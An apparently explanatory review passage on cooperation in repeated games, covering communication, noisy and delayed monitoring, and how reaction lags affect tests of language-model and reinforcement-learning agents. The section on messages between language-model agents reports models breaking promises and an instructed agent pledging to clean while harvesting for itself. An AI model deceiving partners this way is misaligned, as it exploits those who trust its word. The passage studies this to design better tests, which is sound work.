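Oprea and colleagues' game differed from Friedman and Oprea's in the number of players, the range of choices and the amount of practice. The Düsseldorf results help to separate these effects. Groups of four failed there even with two buttons and 21 matches, and pairs did much worse once they had a slider. Either a larger group or a wider range of choices can therefore undo much of what fast reactions achieve. A high cooperation rate between two agents with two actions is weak evidence of how they would behave in a team, even if the tick is the same.

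The message format needs as much care as the tick. An agent that can send one of five fixed signals is like the students who had buttons, and an agent that writes sentences is like those who had free chat. If a tester gives reinforcement-learning agents the signals and language models the sentences, any difference between them could come from the message format.

### Messages between language-model agents

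Language models can write free text, so they might gain from chat as people do. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, using a public-goods game for groups of five. Every agent received 20 tokens per round for 20 rounds, and each contributed token returned 0.32 to every member, close to the 0.3 in Oprea and colleagues' game. The six models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus, which newer models have since replaced. All five agents in a group ran on the same model.

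On average, agents cooperated in 59 percent of cases without communication, 70 percent with private messages alone and 92 percent with public messages. Private messages seem to have reduced cooperation in some groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, cooperated 55.5 percent of the time without communication and 31.5 percent when it could write only to one agent at a time. Private messages allow side deals, but they don't let a group make one agreement that everyone can see.

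These percentages count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so in Seyedin and colleagues' results an agent that gives 1 token out of 20 scores the same as one that gives all 20. Claude scored 100 percent without communication while contributing 10 tokens on average. Public messages doubled its average contribution to 20, but its cooperation rate was already 100 percent and so did not reflect the increase. The average contribution is the better measure when choices are graded.

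The baseline without messages is also unstable. Gemini cooperated 55.5 percent of the time in one experiment and 96 percent in another with what appears to be the same set-up, including no manager. That 40-point gap is larger than the average effect of public messages. Seyedin and colleagues ran only five trials per condition and gave no estimates of variance, so the direction of the public-message effect is more believable than its size.

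Not every model kept its promises. When Qwen could send both public and private messages, it cooperated 62 percent of the time, and about a fifth of its messages containing a promise were deceptive by Seyedin and colleagues' measure. When it could send only public messages, a third of those containing a promise were deceptive. Students in continuous time almost never broke their four-person agreements, so a tester shouldn't assume that a model's promise is as reliable as a student's.

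Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied deception by instructing some agents to mislead the others. All the agents ran on one small model, Gemma-3-12B. In pairs, messages helped honest agents recover from mistakes. After both agents had defected, the chance that a neutral agent would cooperate again rose from 9 to 22 percent with messages. A deceptive agent gained little by lying to a single partner, because the partner could stop cooperating.

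The four-agent game lasted 30 rounds. In each round, an agent either harvested apples, which it shared with everyone else harvesting that round, or cleaned up waste for no reward. Waste built up by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so two cleaners were enough to keep the apples growing. Tirapongprasert and colleagues put one deceptive agent in a group with three agents instructed not to exploit others.

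| Average payoff per round | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each of the other three | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Whole group | 10.18 | 11.27 |

Messages almost doubled the deceptive agent's payoff and reduced each of the other agents' payoffs by about a third. In 43 percent of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive agent had pledged to clean. The others cleaned more often when they could read messages. They could have punished the deceptive agent by no longer cleaning, but the apples would then have dwindled for everyone. The students faced the same obstacle to punishment. The group's total payoff still rose, so a tester who recorded only total earnings would have seen an improvement.

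Even in honest groups that mixed neutral and benevolent agents, messages lowered total earnings by 6 to 11 percent because the agents coordinated on cleaning too much and left apples unpicked.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues told certain agents to deceive, so their results show what a deceptive agent can do with a public channel but don't measure how often models lie unprompted. A test of group communication should therefore include one scripted free-rider that promises to contribute and doesn't, and should report each member's payoff separately.

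Agents that are given a communication channel may not use it. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), groups of five agents worked on tasks with an optional message board and no instruction to use it. Among OpenAI's models, the average number of messages per run ranged from zero for Luna to about 35 for Astra. The tasks were not dilemmas, but the same could happen in a public-goods game, where a model that ignores the board would in effect be playing in the silent condition. The number of messages each agent sends therefore belongs in the results, next to its contributions.

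Both dilemma studies used rounds, so neither shows whether language models, like the students in Oprea and colleagues' experiment, gain more from chat when they can also react quickly. Testing this would require the same four conditions (fast and slow play, each with and without free chat) and many more than five groups in each.

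## Noisy, hidden and late information about other players

Friedman and Oprea's students saw their partner's current choice on the screen, and the display was accurate. Fast reactions are much less useful without accurate information. A student who had to guess whether her partner had defected could still have retaliated within a second, but she might have punished a partner who was still cooperating.

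Suppose two firms have agreed to keep output low so that prices stay high. If they see only the market price, their information is noisy, because a low price could mean that the other firm is cheating or that customers are buying less. Both firms still see the same price. If each firm instead gets its own unreliable report on the other's sales, the information is also private. A false report may then lead one firm to raise its output in retaliation, and the other firm, whose own reports looked fine, will think the increase was unprovoked. Information is late if the reports are accurate but arrive a month after the sales.

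A fixed delay is the simplest of these problems to analyse, because it adds directly to the reaction lag. With the Mix-a payoffs (x = 18, y = 4), an observation delay of ten seconds in a one-minute match raises the lag from about 0.01 to 0.18. Friedman and Oprea's formula then predicts a median mutual cooperation rate of 25 percent instead of 96 percent. Noise, by contrast, sometimes leads players to punish a partner who cooperated.

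### A shared signal with more and more noise

In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) had 240 people at Ohio State University play a mild prisoner's dilemma (x = 13, y = 1) in rounds, with a 90 percent chance of another round after each one. After every round, both players saw the same number, which was 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had, plus a random error. Players learned their earnings only when the match ended, so they couldn't use them during play to work out what their partner had done.

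The average size of the error was 0, 1, 4 or 10. In one of two control conditions, players saw no number. In the other, they saw their partner's choice accurately but got a new partner every round. The scores below are average earnings, scaled so that constant mutual defection scores 0 and constant mutual cooperation scores 1.

| Condition | Highest score in a symmetric equilibrium | Observed score |
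|---|---|---|
| No error | 1 | 0.85 |
| Average error 1 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Average error 4 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Average error 10 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No number shown | 0 | 0.27 |
| New partner every round | 0 | 0.42 |

People earned less as the noise increased, but their earnings fell more slowly than theory predicts. With small errors they earned less than in the best equilibrium, and with large errors they earned more than any symmetric equilibrium allows. These scores aren't cooperation rates, because a pair averages 0.61 even when only one player cooperates. A score of 0.47 is therefore compatible with very little mutual cooperation.

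In most conditions, the best-fitting strategy was to cooperate if the latest number was above a threshold. A larger error makes this rule much less reliable. With an average error of 1, the number falls below 18 after 7 percent of rounds in which both players cooperated and 50 percent of rounds in which one defected. With an average error of 10, the figures are 41 and 50 percent, so a player can learn almost nothing about the partner from a low number.

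### Errors that only one player sees

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) compared accurate, shared and private information in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, keeping the average payoffs the same. The details here come from their 2015 draft of the same title. In the experiment, 206 people at New York University played repeated games with a 90 percent chance of continuing after each round. The payoffs were again mild (x ≈ 12.6, y ≈ 2.6).

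In the accurate condition, players saw their partner's actual choice. In the other two, the computer reported each choice, and its reports were wrong 10 percent of the time. In the shared condition both players saw both reports, while in the private condition each player saw only the report about their partner.

In theory, cooperation is much harder to sustain when reports are private. Suppose Ann is sure that Ben is cooperating and that he punishes every bad report about her. If she receives a bad report about him, she concludes that it is a mistake and ignores it, because punishing him would only provoke him. But if she ignores all bad reports, Ben can defect without consequences. An equilibrium with cooperation therefore requires both players to randomise, in carefully balanced proportions, so that neither is ever certain what the other will do.

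People cooperated anyway. The first two rows of the table cover the last four matches.

| Cooperation | Accurate | Noisy, shared | Noisy, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| In all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| After cooperating and seeing a defection | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| After defecting and seeing cooperation | 22% | 47% | 35% |

Cooperation over all rounds was significantly higher with shared noisy reports than with accurate information. This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, in which noise lowered earnings. The kind of noise may explain the difference, since a report that is right nine times out of ten and concerns one named player is easier to interpret than a single number that depends on both players' choices.

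Players also adapted. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette estimate that about half of the players in both noisy conditions used strategies that tolerate a first bad report, compared with a third in the accurate condition. With private reports, about a fifth seem to have kept a running tally, adding to it for each good report and subtracting for each bad one, and cooperated unless the tally was negative.

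Private errors also remove a way of repairing cooperation that worked well in continuous time. In Friedman and Oprea's matches, the player who had defected was usually the first to return to cooperation. But a player whose cooperation appears as a defection on her partner's screen doesn't know there is anything to repair.

### When a choice misfires

Noise can also affect the choice itself, so that a player who means to cooperate defects by accident. The partner then sees the action accurately but not the intention behind it. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), studied this with 384 people at Harvard. Participants played in rounds, with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each one, and the computer reversed each choice with a known probability. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

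The study measures two kinds of tolerance. Leniency is how often a player keeps cooperating right after the partner's first defection. Forgiveness is how often a player who has been defecting in response to an earlier defection goes back to cooperating. With the payoffs most favourable to cooperation (x = 12.5, y = 2.5), the results in the last four matches were:

| Chance of a misfire | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
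|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People became more tolerant when a defection could be an accident, and cooperation did not fall at the lower error rate. At the higher error rate, cooperation also depended on the payoffs. It was between 49 and 61 percent in the three games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 32 percent in the harshest game (x ≈ 16.7, y ≈ 6.7), where cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium.

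Grim trigger shows why some tolerance is necessary. If both players mean to cooperate and each choice misfires with probability 1/8, the chance of a round without a misfire is (7/8)², or 77 percent. The first misfire comes after about four rounds on average, halfway through a typical match, and grim trigger never returns to cooperation afterward.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber simulated how much each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies that people appeared to use. With the most favourable payoffs and the higher error rate, the average points per match were:

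| Strategy | Lenient | Forgiving | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect only after two defections in a row, then copy again | Yes | Yes | 29.7 |
| Defect for good after three rounds in a row with a defection | Yes | No | 29.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | No | Yes | 29.0 |
| Grim trigger | No | No | 24.0 |
| Always defect | – | – | 21.0 |

Either kind of tolerance alone recovered most of what grim trigger lost, and having both added little. This depends on the game, though. In the harshest game, always defecting earned the most.

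Kindness doesn't seem to explain the leniency. Participants also divided money with a stranger, and those who gave more weren't more lenient. Many said they had treated a first defection as probably an accident. An AI agent that only maximizes its score would therefore have the same reason to be lenient, provided it accounts for the chance that a player's choice is carried out wrongly. FORRT's replication catalogue page *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one successful replication of the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

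### Favours without immediate reciprocity

The three experiments above all used rounds. *Essays on Cooperation and Reciprocity* (Roy, 2013), a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, studied hidden information in continuous time. From time to time, one member of a pair got a chance to do the other a favour that cost less than it was worth to the recipient. Only the player who got the chance knew about it. A partner who did no favours might be selfish or might have had no opportunity, and players could not repay a favour until they got a chance of their own.

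Pairs exchanged considerably fewer favours than in the most efficient equilibrium, even when favours were worth far more to the receiver than they cost the giver and opportunities to do them came often. Players did more favours when they could see each other's opportunities or could communicate before the match.

Decisions to stop or restart favours depended more on how long it had been since the last one than on a count of favours given and received. Roy had expected that players might keep such a count, as some theories propose. The time since the last favour is a sensible thing to watch, but it takes a while to become informative. If a partner gets a chance to do a favour every ten seconds on average and always uses it, the probability of seeing no favour is 90 percent over one second and still 14 percent over 20 seconds. A player who can react in half a second therefore has to wait much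 longer than that to tell whether the partner has stopped.

### Why shorter intervals can weaken cooperation

When players have accurate information about each other, shortening the tick (the interval between choices) reduces what a defector can gain. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) showed that with noisy information it also has a drawback, and Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) found that in many markets this drawback eventually outweighs the benefit and makes cooperation impossible. *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion* (Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, 2019) explains both results and tests them in the laboratory. A shorter tick gives a player less evidence for each choice. Players who punish on weak evidence make many harmful mistakes, but those who require strong evidence in every interval rarely catch a defector.

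Their experiment gives a numerical example if we treat each period as one second. When both firms keep output low, the price averages 6 and each firm earns 2 points per second. If one firm cheats, the price averages 5 and that firm earns 4. If both cheat, they earn nothing. Random shocks with a standard deviation of 1.3 move the price every second.

Suppose the firms treat any price below 5.5 as a sign of cheating. Over one second, the price has a 35 percent chance of falling below 5.5 if both firms are honest and a 65 percent chance if one cheats. Over ten seconds, the shocks partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the average price shrinks to 1.3/√10, or 0.41. The average then has an 11 percent chance of falling below 5.5 if both are honest and an 89 percent chance if one cheats.

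If the firms applied the 5.5 rule every second, an honest pair would have at least one false alarm in 99 percent of ten-second stretches. Lowering the threshold to about 3.06 would bring that figure back to 11 percent. But a firm that cheated for one second would then trigger punishment only 6.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent if it had been honest.

Punishment deters cheating only if the added risk of punishment, multiplied by the value of future cooperation, at least equals the gain from cheating once. The table compares three intervals between choices, on the assumption that punishment ends cooperation for good. At every interval, the threshold gives an honest pair the same 11 percent risk of a false alarm every ten seconds.

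| Interval between choices | Gain from cheating for one interval | Added probability of punishment | Future cooperation must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20 points | 78 percentage points | 26 points |
| 1 second | 2 points | 5.6 percentage points | 36 points |
| 0.1 second | 0.2 points | 0.14 percentage points | 143 points |

Cooperation is easiest to sustain when the interval between choices is neither very short nor very long. As the interval shrinks, the added risk of punishment falls faster than the gain from cheating. Very long intervals also make cooperation hard to sustain, because each act of cheating gains more. With a minute between choices, cheating once gains 120 points, so future cooperation would have to be worth at least that much even if punishment were certain.

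Letting firms choose every second but judge each other only on ten-second averages is a flawed remedy, because a firm can watch the average develop. If the price has averaged 6.5 for nine seconds, the ten-second average will stay above 5.5 even if the last price is zero, so the firm can cheat in the last second without risk. If the price has been very low, punishment is coming anyway, so the firm has little reason to stay honest. Firms can't do this in the ten-second row of the table because they have to keep the same output for the whole interval.

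The result also depends on the type of evidence. According to Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, theory predicts that fast play does more harm when signals are good news, which arrives more often if players cooperate, than when they are bad news, which arrives more often if players defect. Roy's favours are good news, and a short period without one is only weak evidence of defection. Suppose instead that an alarm goes off about once every 100 seconds if a player cooperates and once every ten seconds if she defects. An alarm is then ten times as likely under defection, however short the tick, so it makes sense to respond quickly.

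### A laboratory test of the trade-off

To test the theory, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had 288 people at Tilburg University each play seven matches of this game in rounds. Depending on the condition, players could change their output every period, every second period or every third. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium only when players can change their output every second period. In half of the sessions, each pair could also chat for two minutes before a match.

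| Output can change | Cooperation, no chat | Cooperation, chat | Periods until first defection, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every period | 28% | 70% | 2.9 |
| Every 2 periods | 24% | 74% | 5.9 |
| Every 3 periods | 23% | 66% | 3.1 |

Without chat, cooperation was low in every condition and the interval made no significant difference. With chat, pairs in the middle condition cooperated about twice as long before the first defection, as the theory predicts. But matches in that condition also happened to last longer, which left more time for cooperation. After the researchers adjusted for match length, the middle condition still had a higher average cooperation rate than the other two, but cooperation no longer lasted significantly longer than in the fastest condition.

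Some of the best evidence comes from players' chat messages. When players could change output every period, 19 percent of chats discussed waiting for more evidence before punishing, compared with 5 percent when they could change it only every third period. Players evidently recognised the danger of reacting too fast. But chat itself mattered far more than the interval, raising cooperation by about 40 to 50 percentage points. The intervals also differed only by a factor of three, a small range compared with that of the reaction lags in the continuous-time experiments.

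### Waiting for late information

When information arrives after a random delay, players may learn of the same event at different times. Suppose a player defects by accident, and separate reports reach the two players after delays that average two seconds. The reports arrive more than a second apart 61 percent of the time. If both players respond as soon as they hear, one starts the agreed punishment before the other knows the reason, and the other may mistake it for a new defection.

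*Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2014) solves this by having players wait until all the relevant reports have very probably arrived. In the example, if the delays are exponentially distributed, both reports arrive within ten seconds about 99 percent of the time, so players who wait that long will nearly always respond to the same facts.

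Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers prove that such strategies work in two settings. In one, each player's signal of what happened in a round is almost perfect, but it arrives after a random delay or never arrives. In the other, signals are noisy and shared but late, and players can exchange messages after every round. In both settings they extend the folk theorem, which says that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than she could guarantee herself. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the theorem to games in which accurate information arrives after a fixed delay.

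Players have to keep cooperating while they wait, even though a partner could take advantage of this. One technique, which theorists also use for private information, divides the match into separate interleaved games. With a ten-second wait, for example, the choice in second 21 would depend only on what happened in seconds 1 and 11, and the choice in second 22 only on seconds 2 and 12. A defection then has consequences ten seconds later.

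This is compatible with the finding that fast play can make cooperation impossible, because the two results hold different things constant. In the folk theorem, the rounds and the quality of their signals stay fixed while players become more patient. Sannikov and Skrzypacz keep the players' patience fixed and shorten the rounds, which leaves less evidence in each one. Waiting therefore does little harm in a long enough match, but in a one-minute match a ten-second wait gives a defector a sixth of the game.

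There is little direct evidence on late information. Aoyagi and Fréchette report that Cason and Khan (1999) compared immediate and delayed accurate information in a repeated public-goods game and found no significant difference in contributions. That experiment used rounds, so it doesn't show how a delay would affect people who can otherwise react within a second.

### Separating speed from signal quality

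Shortening the tick in a noisy game can easily make an agent's information more accurate too. Suppose an agent gets one report per tick on its partner's choice, and each report is wrong 10 percent of the time. With one tick per second, the agent has a 10 percent chance of being misled in any given second. With nine ticks per second and a partner who doesn't switch, the majority of the nine reports is wrong less than once in a thousand seconds. If the agents cooperate more at nine ticks per second, better information could be the whole reason.

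The tester should therefore set the tick and the signal separately. One series of tests can keep the error rate per report constant, and another the amount of evidence per second, so that each report becomes less reliable as the tick gets shorter. Faster play should help much more in the first series than in the second, where it may do harm. The tester should also separately control the observation delay and whether agents see the same reports. Whether agents know the error rate matters too, because an agent that believes its information is accurate has no reason to suspect that a bad report about its partner is wrong.

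Noise changes what counts as good play as well. In a game with accurate information, a tester might reasonably measure only how fast an agent answers a defection. With noise, the fastest retaliator may be the agent that destroys the most cooperation. Scripted partners can measure the different abilities one at a time:

- A partner that defects once and then cooperates again shows whether the agent tolerates a single defection and, if it retaliates, how many ticks it takes to return to cooperation.
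- A partner that starts defecting and never stops shows how much evidence the agent needs before it protects itself.

The tester needs both scores, because an agent that cooperates unconditionally would score perfectly with the first partner while the second exploited it for the whole match. Running the same scripts without noise provides a baseline. The people at Harvard changed how tolerant they were between the two conditions. An agent whose tolerance stays the same is probably not taking the possibility of error into account.

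## How time passes for language-model and reinforcement-learning agents

A student in a continuous-time experiment needs about half a second to notice a defection and press a key. An AI agent's reaction lag can range from a thousandth of a match to almost half of it, and this lag depends at least as much on how the tester connects the agent to the game as on the agent itself.

### The parts of an agent's reaction lag

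Suppose a language model plays a prisoner's dilemma that keeps running while the model computes its moves, and its partner defects. The model has to finish its current decision before it receives a new observation of the game. That observation has to cross the network to the model, which computes a reply and sends it back. The game then applies the reply only at the next tick.

Wang and colleagues published enough measurements from ROAR, their shooting game, to estimate these parts. GPT-5.4 took a median of 1.46 seconds to answer, including a network round trip of about 0.03 seconds, and in one version the game advanced every 0.25 seconds. A defection can come at any point while the model is making its previous decision, so on average half of that decision time remains.

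| Part of the lag | Average (seconds) | Longest (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the previous decision | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| Network transit | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Computing the reply | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Waiting for the next tick | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Total | 2.31 | 3.17 |
| Share of a one-minute match | 0.039 | 0.053 |

The average lag is equivalent to dividing the match into 26 rounds. The students' lag was about 1 percent of the match.

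Other models are much faster or slower. The next table repeats the calculation for two more models from ROAR and for GPT-6.1-sol, which took 19 seconds per response on arcade-style games in *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026). The last column applies Friedman and Oprea's formula with the Mix-a payoffs (x = 18, y = 4). The formula assumes that both players have the same lag and weigh their losses as the students seemed to, so the column shows how much speed alone could matter and isn't a forecast.

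| Model | Median or mean response (seconds) | Average lag (seconds) | Share of a one-minute match | Mutual cooperation from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.46 | 2.3 | 0.039 | 0.84 |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.24 | 5.0 | 0.083 | 0.65 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 18.97 | 28.6 | 0.476 | 0 |

Gemma answers well within one tick, so its lag is exactly one tick, and it would retaliate faster than a student.

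Testers often report only part of the lag. Pan and colleagues distinguish response latency, the time from observation to response, from action age, the time from observation until the action takes effect. In one of their Snake games, a left turn was safe when the model observed the board, but the response took 824 milliseconds, longer than the game's 667-millisecond tick. The snake had moved on by then, and the turn killed it. Action age is the better measure, but it leaves out the time before the observation. For GPT-5.4, the response latency is 1.46 seconds, the average action age is 1.58 seconds, and the average reaction lag, which includes that time, is 2.31 seconds.

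An action can also take time to carry out. In *Beyond Scaling* (2026), a test of language models in real-time contests, longer moves cause longer delays and every attack locks the agent into an animation. The software also spaces out actions to stay within the model provider's rate limits.

### A world that waits

In most multi-agent tests, the game stops until every agent has answered. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a short loop in which the program waits for the agent's reasoning and action, applies the action, adds the new state to the record and starts again.

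If the simulator pauses while a model thinks, the lag is one tick for both Gemma and GPT-6.1-sol, unless the simulator also holds back the payoffs until the reply, as in Calford and Oprea's freeze. This makes comparisons between models fair in one sense, since they all have the same chance to retaliate, but the results may not carry over to environments that keep running. GPT-6.1-sol outscored Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of choices, in five of Pan and colleagues' six games when the games were paused. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5.

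### A world that runs on

ROAR separates the game from the agents by running each in its own thread, a part of a program that runs in parallel with the others.

1. The game writes each agent's current view into a memory slot, together with a version number.
2. Each agent reads its slot. If the version number is new, the agent passes the view to its model. If not, it waits briefly and checks again.
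3. When the model answers, the agent puts the chosen action into a second slot and goes back to step 2.
4. At every tick, the game checks all the action slots. If it finds an action, it uses it and empties the slot. If a slot is empty because the agent is late, the game uses a default action, which in Wang and colleagues' experiments meant doing nothing.
5. The game applies all the actions together, overwrites the old views with new ones, raises the version number and sleeps until the next tick.

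Each reply counts for only one tick. Wang and colleagues measured how often the game received an agent's own action rather than the default. For Qwen-3.5 27B, which typically answered in a fifth of a second, this happened 75 percent of the time with 250-millisecond ticks and 17 percent with 40-millisecond ticks. In a separate experiment with 250-millisecond ticks, adding three seconds to every response reduced that rate from 74 to 8 percent and the average score from 0.33 to 0.12.

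Scores fell most in cooperative play. In the level where four agents collect coins as a team, Gemini-3.1 Pro scored 0.78 when the game waited for the agents to act, 0.13 with 250-millisecond ticks and 0.04 with 40-millisecond ticks. The agents shared a single score, so none had a reason to defect, and the drop reflects late actions rather than unwillingness to cooperate. A tester who looked only at the team's score couldn't tell which was the cause.

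Real seconds also make a test hard to repeat, because a model's speed depends on its provider's servers that day. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, offer an alternative that charges agents for the length of their reasoning. If a model generates n tokens (the word fragments in which it reads and writes) before it acts, the simulated world advances by

Δt = n/κ seconds,

where κ is the number of tokens per simulated second. They set κ to 64. A reply of 40 tokens then takes 0.63 seconds, almost exactly the students' median response to a defection. A reply of 640 tokens takes ten seconds, or a sixth of a one-minute match.

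Thinking still uses up time on this standardized clock. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70 percent of Tang and colleagues' tasks when the world paused, 30 percent when time advanced with each token and 14 percent when it advanced in real time. More reasoning helped all six models they compared when the world paused, but had mixed effects when time kept passing.

Some of this weakness comes from training. Schneider and colleagues trained a small model on Snake and Frogger in the usual way, with the game waiting for each move, and then tested it in games that kept running while it decided. When they cut the time between updates from 400 tokens to 50, the model lost at least 97 percent of its reward. A copy trained in running games, under gradually increasing time pressure, lost 18 percent on the kinds of task it had practised. An agent that retaliates late may therefore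 be slow because it was never trained under time pressure.

### When slowness looks like a choice

A shooting game has a natural way to do nothing, but in a prisoner's dilemma a player is always either cooperating or defecting. When an agent's action arrives late, the tester has to decide whether to count the agent as cooperating, defecting or repeating its last choice, and this decision can determine the result. Suppose an agent always chooses to cooperate, but only 8 percent of its actions arrive in time. If the default is to defect, the agent is recorded as cooperating 8 percent of the time. If the default is to cooperate, an equally slow agent that always chooses to defect is recorded as cooperating 92 percent of the time.

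In extended dilemmas, doing nothing can count as cooperation or defection, depending on the game. *SocialJax* measures cooperation in Clean Up by how much of the river the agents clean, and in Commons Harvest by how many apples they leave. An agent too slow to do anything would therefore look like a free-rider in Clean Up but cooperative in Commons Harvest.

Pan and colleagues keep the agent's last control active until a new one arrives, which avoids arbitrary defaults but has its own bias. Suppose GPT-5.4 plays tit-for-tat under this rule with the average lag of 2.3 seconds. With the same strategy throughout, it looks patient because it keeps cooperating for 2.3 seconds after its partner defects, then vindictive because it keeps defecting for 2.3 seconds after its partner returns to cooperation.

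A slow agent may also miss a defection completely. ROAR's slots hold only the latest view, and Tang and colleagues' setup likewise skips the frames that pass while a model is generating. GPT-5.4 would look at the game once every 1.46 seconds, so it would have about a 34 percent chance of seeing a defection that lasts half a second. It would miss the other 66 percent, and its lack of response would look like forgiveness. Friedman and Oprea's blitzing players, who defected and switched back before anyone could react, would do well against it.

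Testers can guard against these errors by logging the time of each observation, reply and applied action, and by marking every default action as a default. They can also include the partner's recent choices in each observation. Schneider and colleagues insert new observations into the model's reasoning as they arrive, so that it can revise its decision before answering. Updating every 200 tokens raised the reward on familiar Snake tasks from 0.56 to 0.94.

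### Strategies written in advance

A tester can also have the model write a program that plays in its place. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to describe strategies for a repeated game in words, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. Each model then turned its descriptions into short Python programs. Willis and colleagues discarded programs that crashed but kept those with poor logic, and collected 9,216 in all. The programs played 20 rounds in groups of 4 to 256, and each could use how many other players had cooperated in earlier rounds.

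One typical public-spirited program written by Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperates in the first round. After that, it cooperates whenever at least half of the others cooperated in the previous round. Below that level, its probability of cooperating falls from 70 to 25 percent as fewer of the others cooperate.

The reaction lag is one round, or 0.05 of the match, and the model's thinking time doesn't affect it. Because the programs run almost instantly, Willis and colleagues could test each one on all 5,461 possible histories of a seven-round game with three opponents. In the public-goods game, the public-spirited programs written by Claude and GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated about two-thirds of the time, and those written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cooperated 39 percent of the time. The selfish programs cooperated between 8 and 14 percent of the time.

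Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copied the model and instructions of better-earning peers. In the public-goods game, groups of 4 ended up with 65 percent of the possible gains and groups of 64 with 4 percent. Weaker incentives to contribute may also explain the difference, since the multiplier stayed at 2 and each unit contributed therefore returned 0.5 to its contributor in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Martínez-Martínez and Normann avoided this problem in Düsseldorf by keeping the main payoffs constant across group sizes.

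The same programs are easy to run with much shorter ticks, but their rules count rounds, not seconds. A typical selfish program by GPT-5.4 Mini defects for two rounds after any round in which fewer than half of the others cooperated, and for good after two such rounds in a row. At 20 rounds a minute, the group has six seconds to recover before the program defects for good, but at 600 it has only a fifth of a second. A tester who changes the tick should ask for new strategies or for rules stated in seconds.

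Programs written in advance also can't show how a model would react to a situation its strategy doesn't cover. They measure how a model plans to play, which may differ from how it plays when it chooses at every step.

### Melting Pot and its successors

Melting Pot, a suite of games released in 2021, set the pattern for testing reinforcement-learning agents in extended dilemmas. The game advances by one step only after every agent has chosen an action. Episodes last 1,000 or 2,000 steps, according to *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), and a player hit by another's beam is out of the game for 50 steps. In a 1,000-step episode, the shortest possible lag is one step, or 0.1 percent of the episode, and one hit removes a player for 5 percent of it.

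Judged by its number of steps, such an episode is closer to continuous time than the students' matches were. But agents often need many steps to switch from cooperation to defection. In the suite's version of the prisoner's dilemma, which *SocialJax* also includes, agents collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens and then meet to compare what they hold. If an agent needs 50 steps to collect enough tokens to change its response, its actual lag is at least 0.05, which is the lag in a 20-round game.

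*SocialJax* keeps Melting Pot's step-based timing and trains agents at least 50 times faster. This saves researchers time, but the agents don't react any faster within the game because they still get one action per step. The language models in OpenSocialJax also get one action per step. None of these suites, as they stand, can show how agents would cooperate if thinking took up time in the game.

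### Moving at the same moment

In a world that advances one step at a time, all agents change their choices at the same instant. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, showed that this simultaneous updating alone can create cooperation.

Huberman and Glance repeated a well-known simulation by Martin Nowak and Robert May, in which players on a square grid play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. The players have no memory and don't plan. Each copies whichever strategy scored highest in its neighbourhood. The simulation started with a single defector in the middle of a 99-by-99 grid of cooperators. When all players updated together, cooperators and defectors formed changing patterns and both survived. When players updated one at a time, in random order, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations. The average number of updates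 per player was the same in both versions.

Part of the reason is probably that a defector that converts all eight of its neighbours at once has nobody left to exploit. If it converts them one at a time, it still has seven cooperators to exploit after converting the first, and its high score attracts more imitators.

The result doesn't hold for every simulation. EvoLudo, an online tutorial on evolutionary games, reports that neighbourhoods help cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma whether players update together or separately. Huberman and Glance's players imitate and don't retaliate, so testers can't use their result to predict what learning agents or language models will do. In their simulation, using older scores increased cooperation, whereas a longer lag reduced it among students. Testers can still easily check for an effect of timing by running the same match once with simultaneous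 moves and once with agents moving one at a time in random order. They should be suspicious of any cooperation that appears in only one version.

### How far ahead a learning agent plans

Training gives reinforcement-learning agents another time scale, set by the discount factor γ. Most algorithms multiply a reward by γ, which is slightly below 1, for every tick before it arrives, so a reward k ticks away counts for γᵏ of its value. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the agent in effect plans over about that many ticks. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 ticks, or ten seconds at ten ticks a second.

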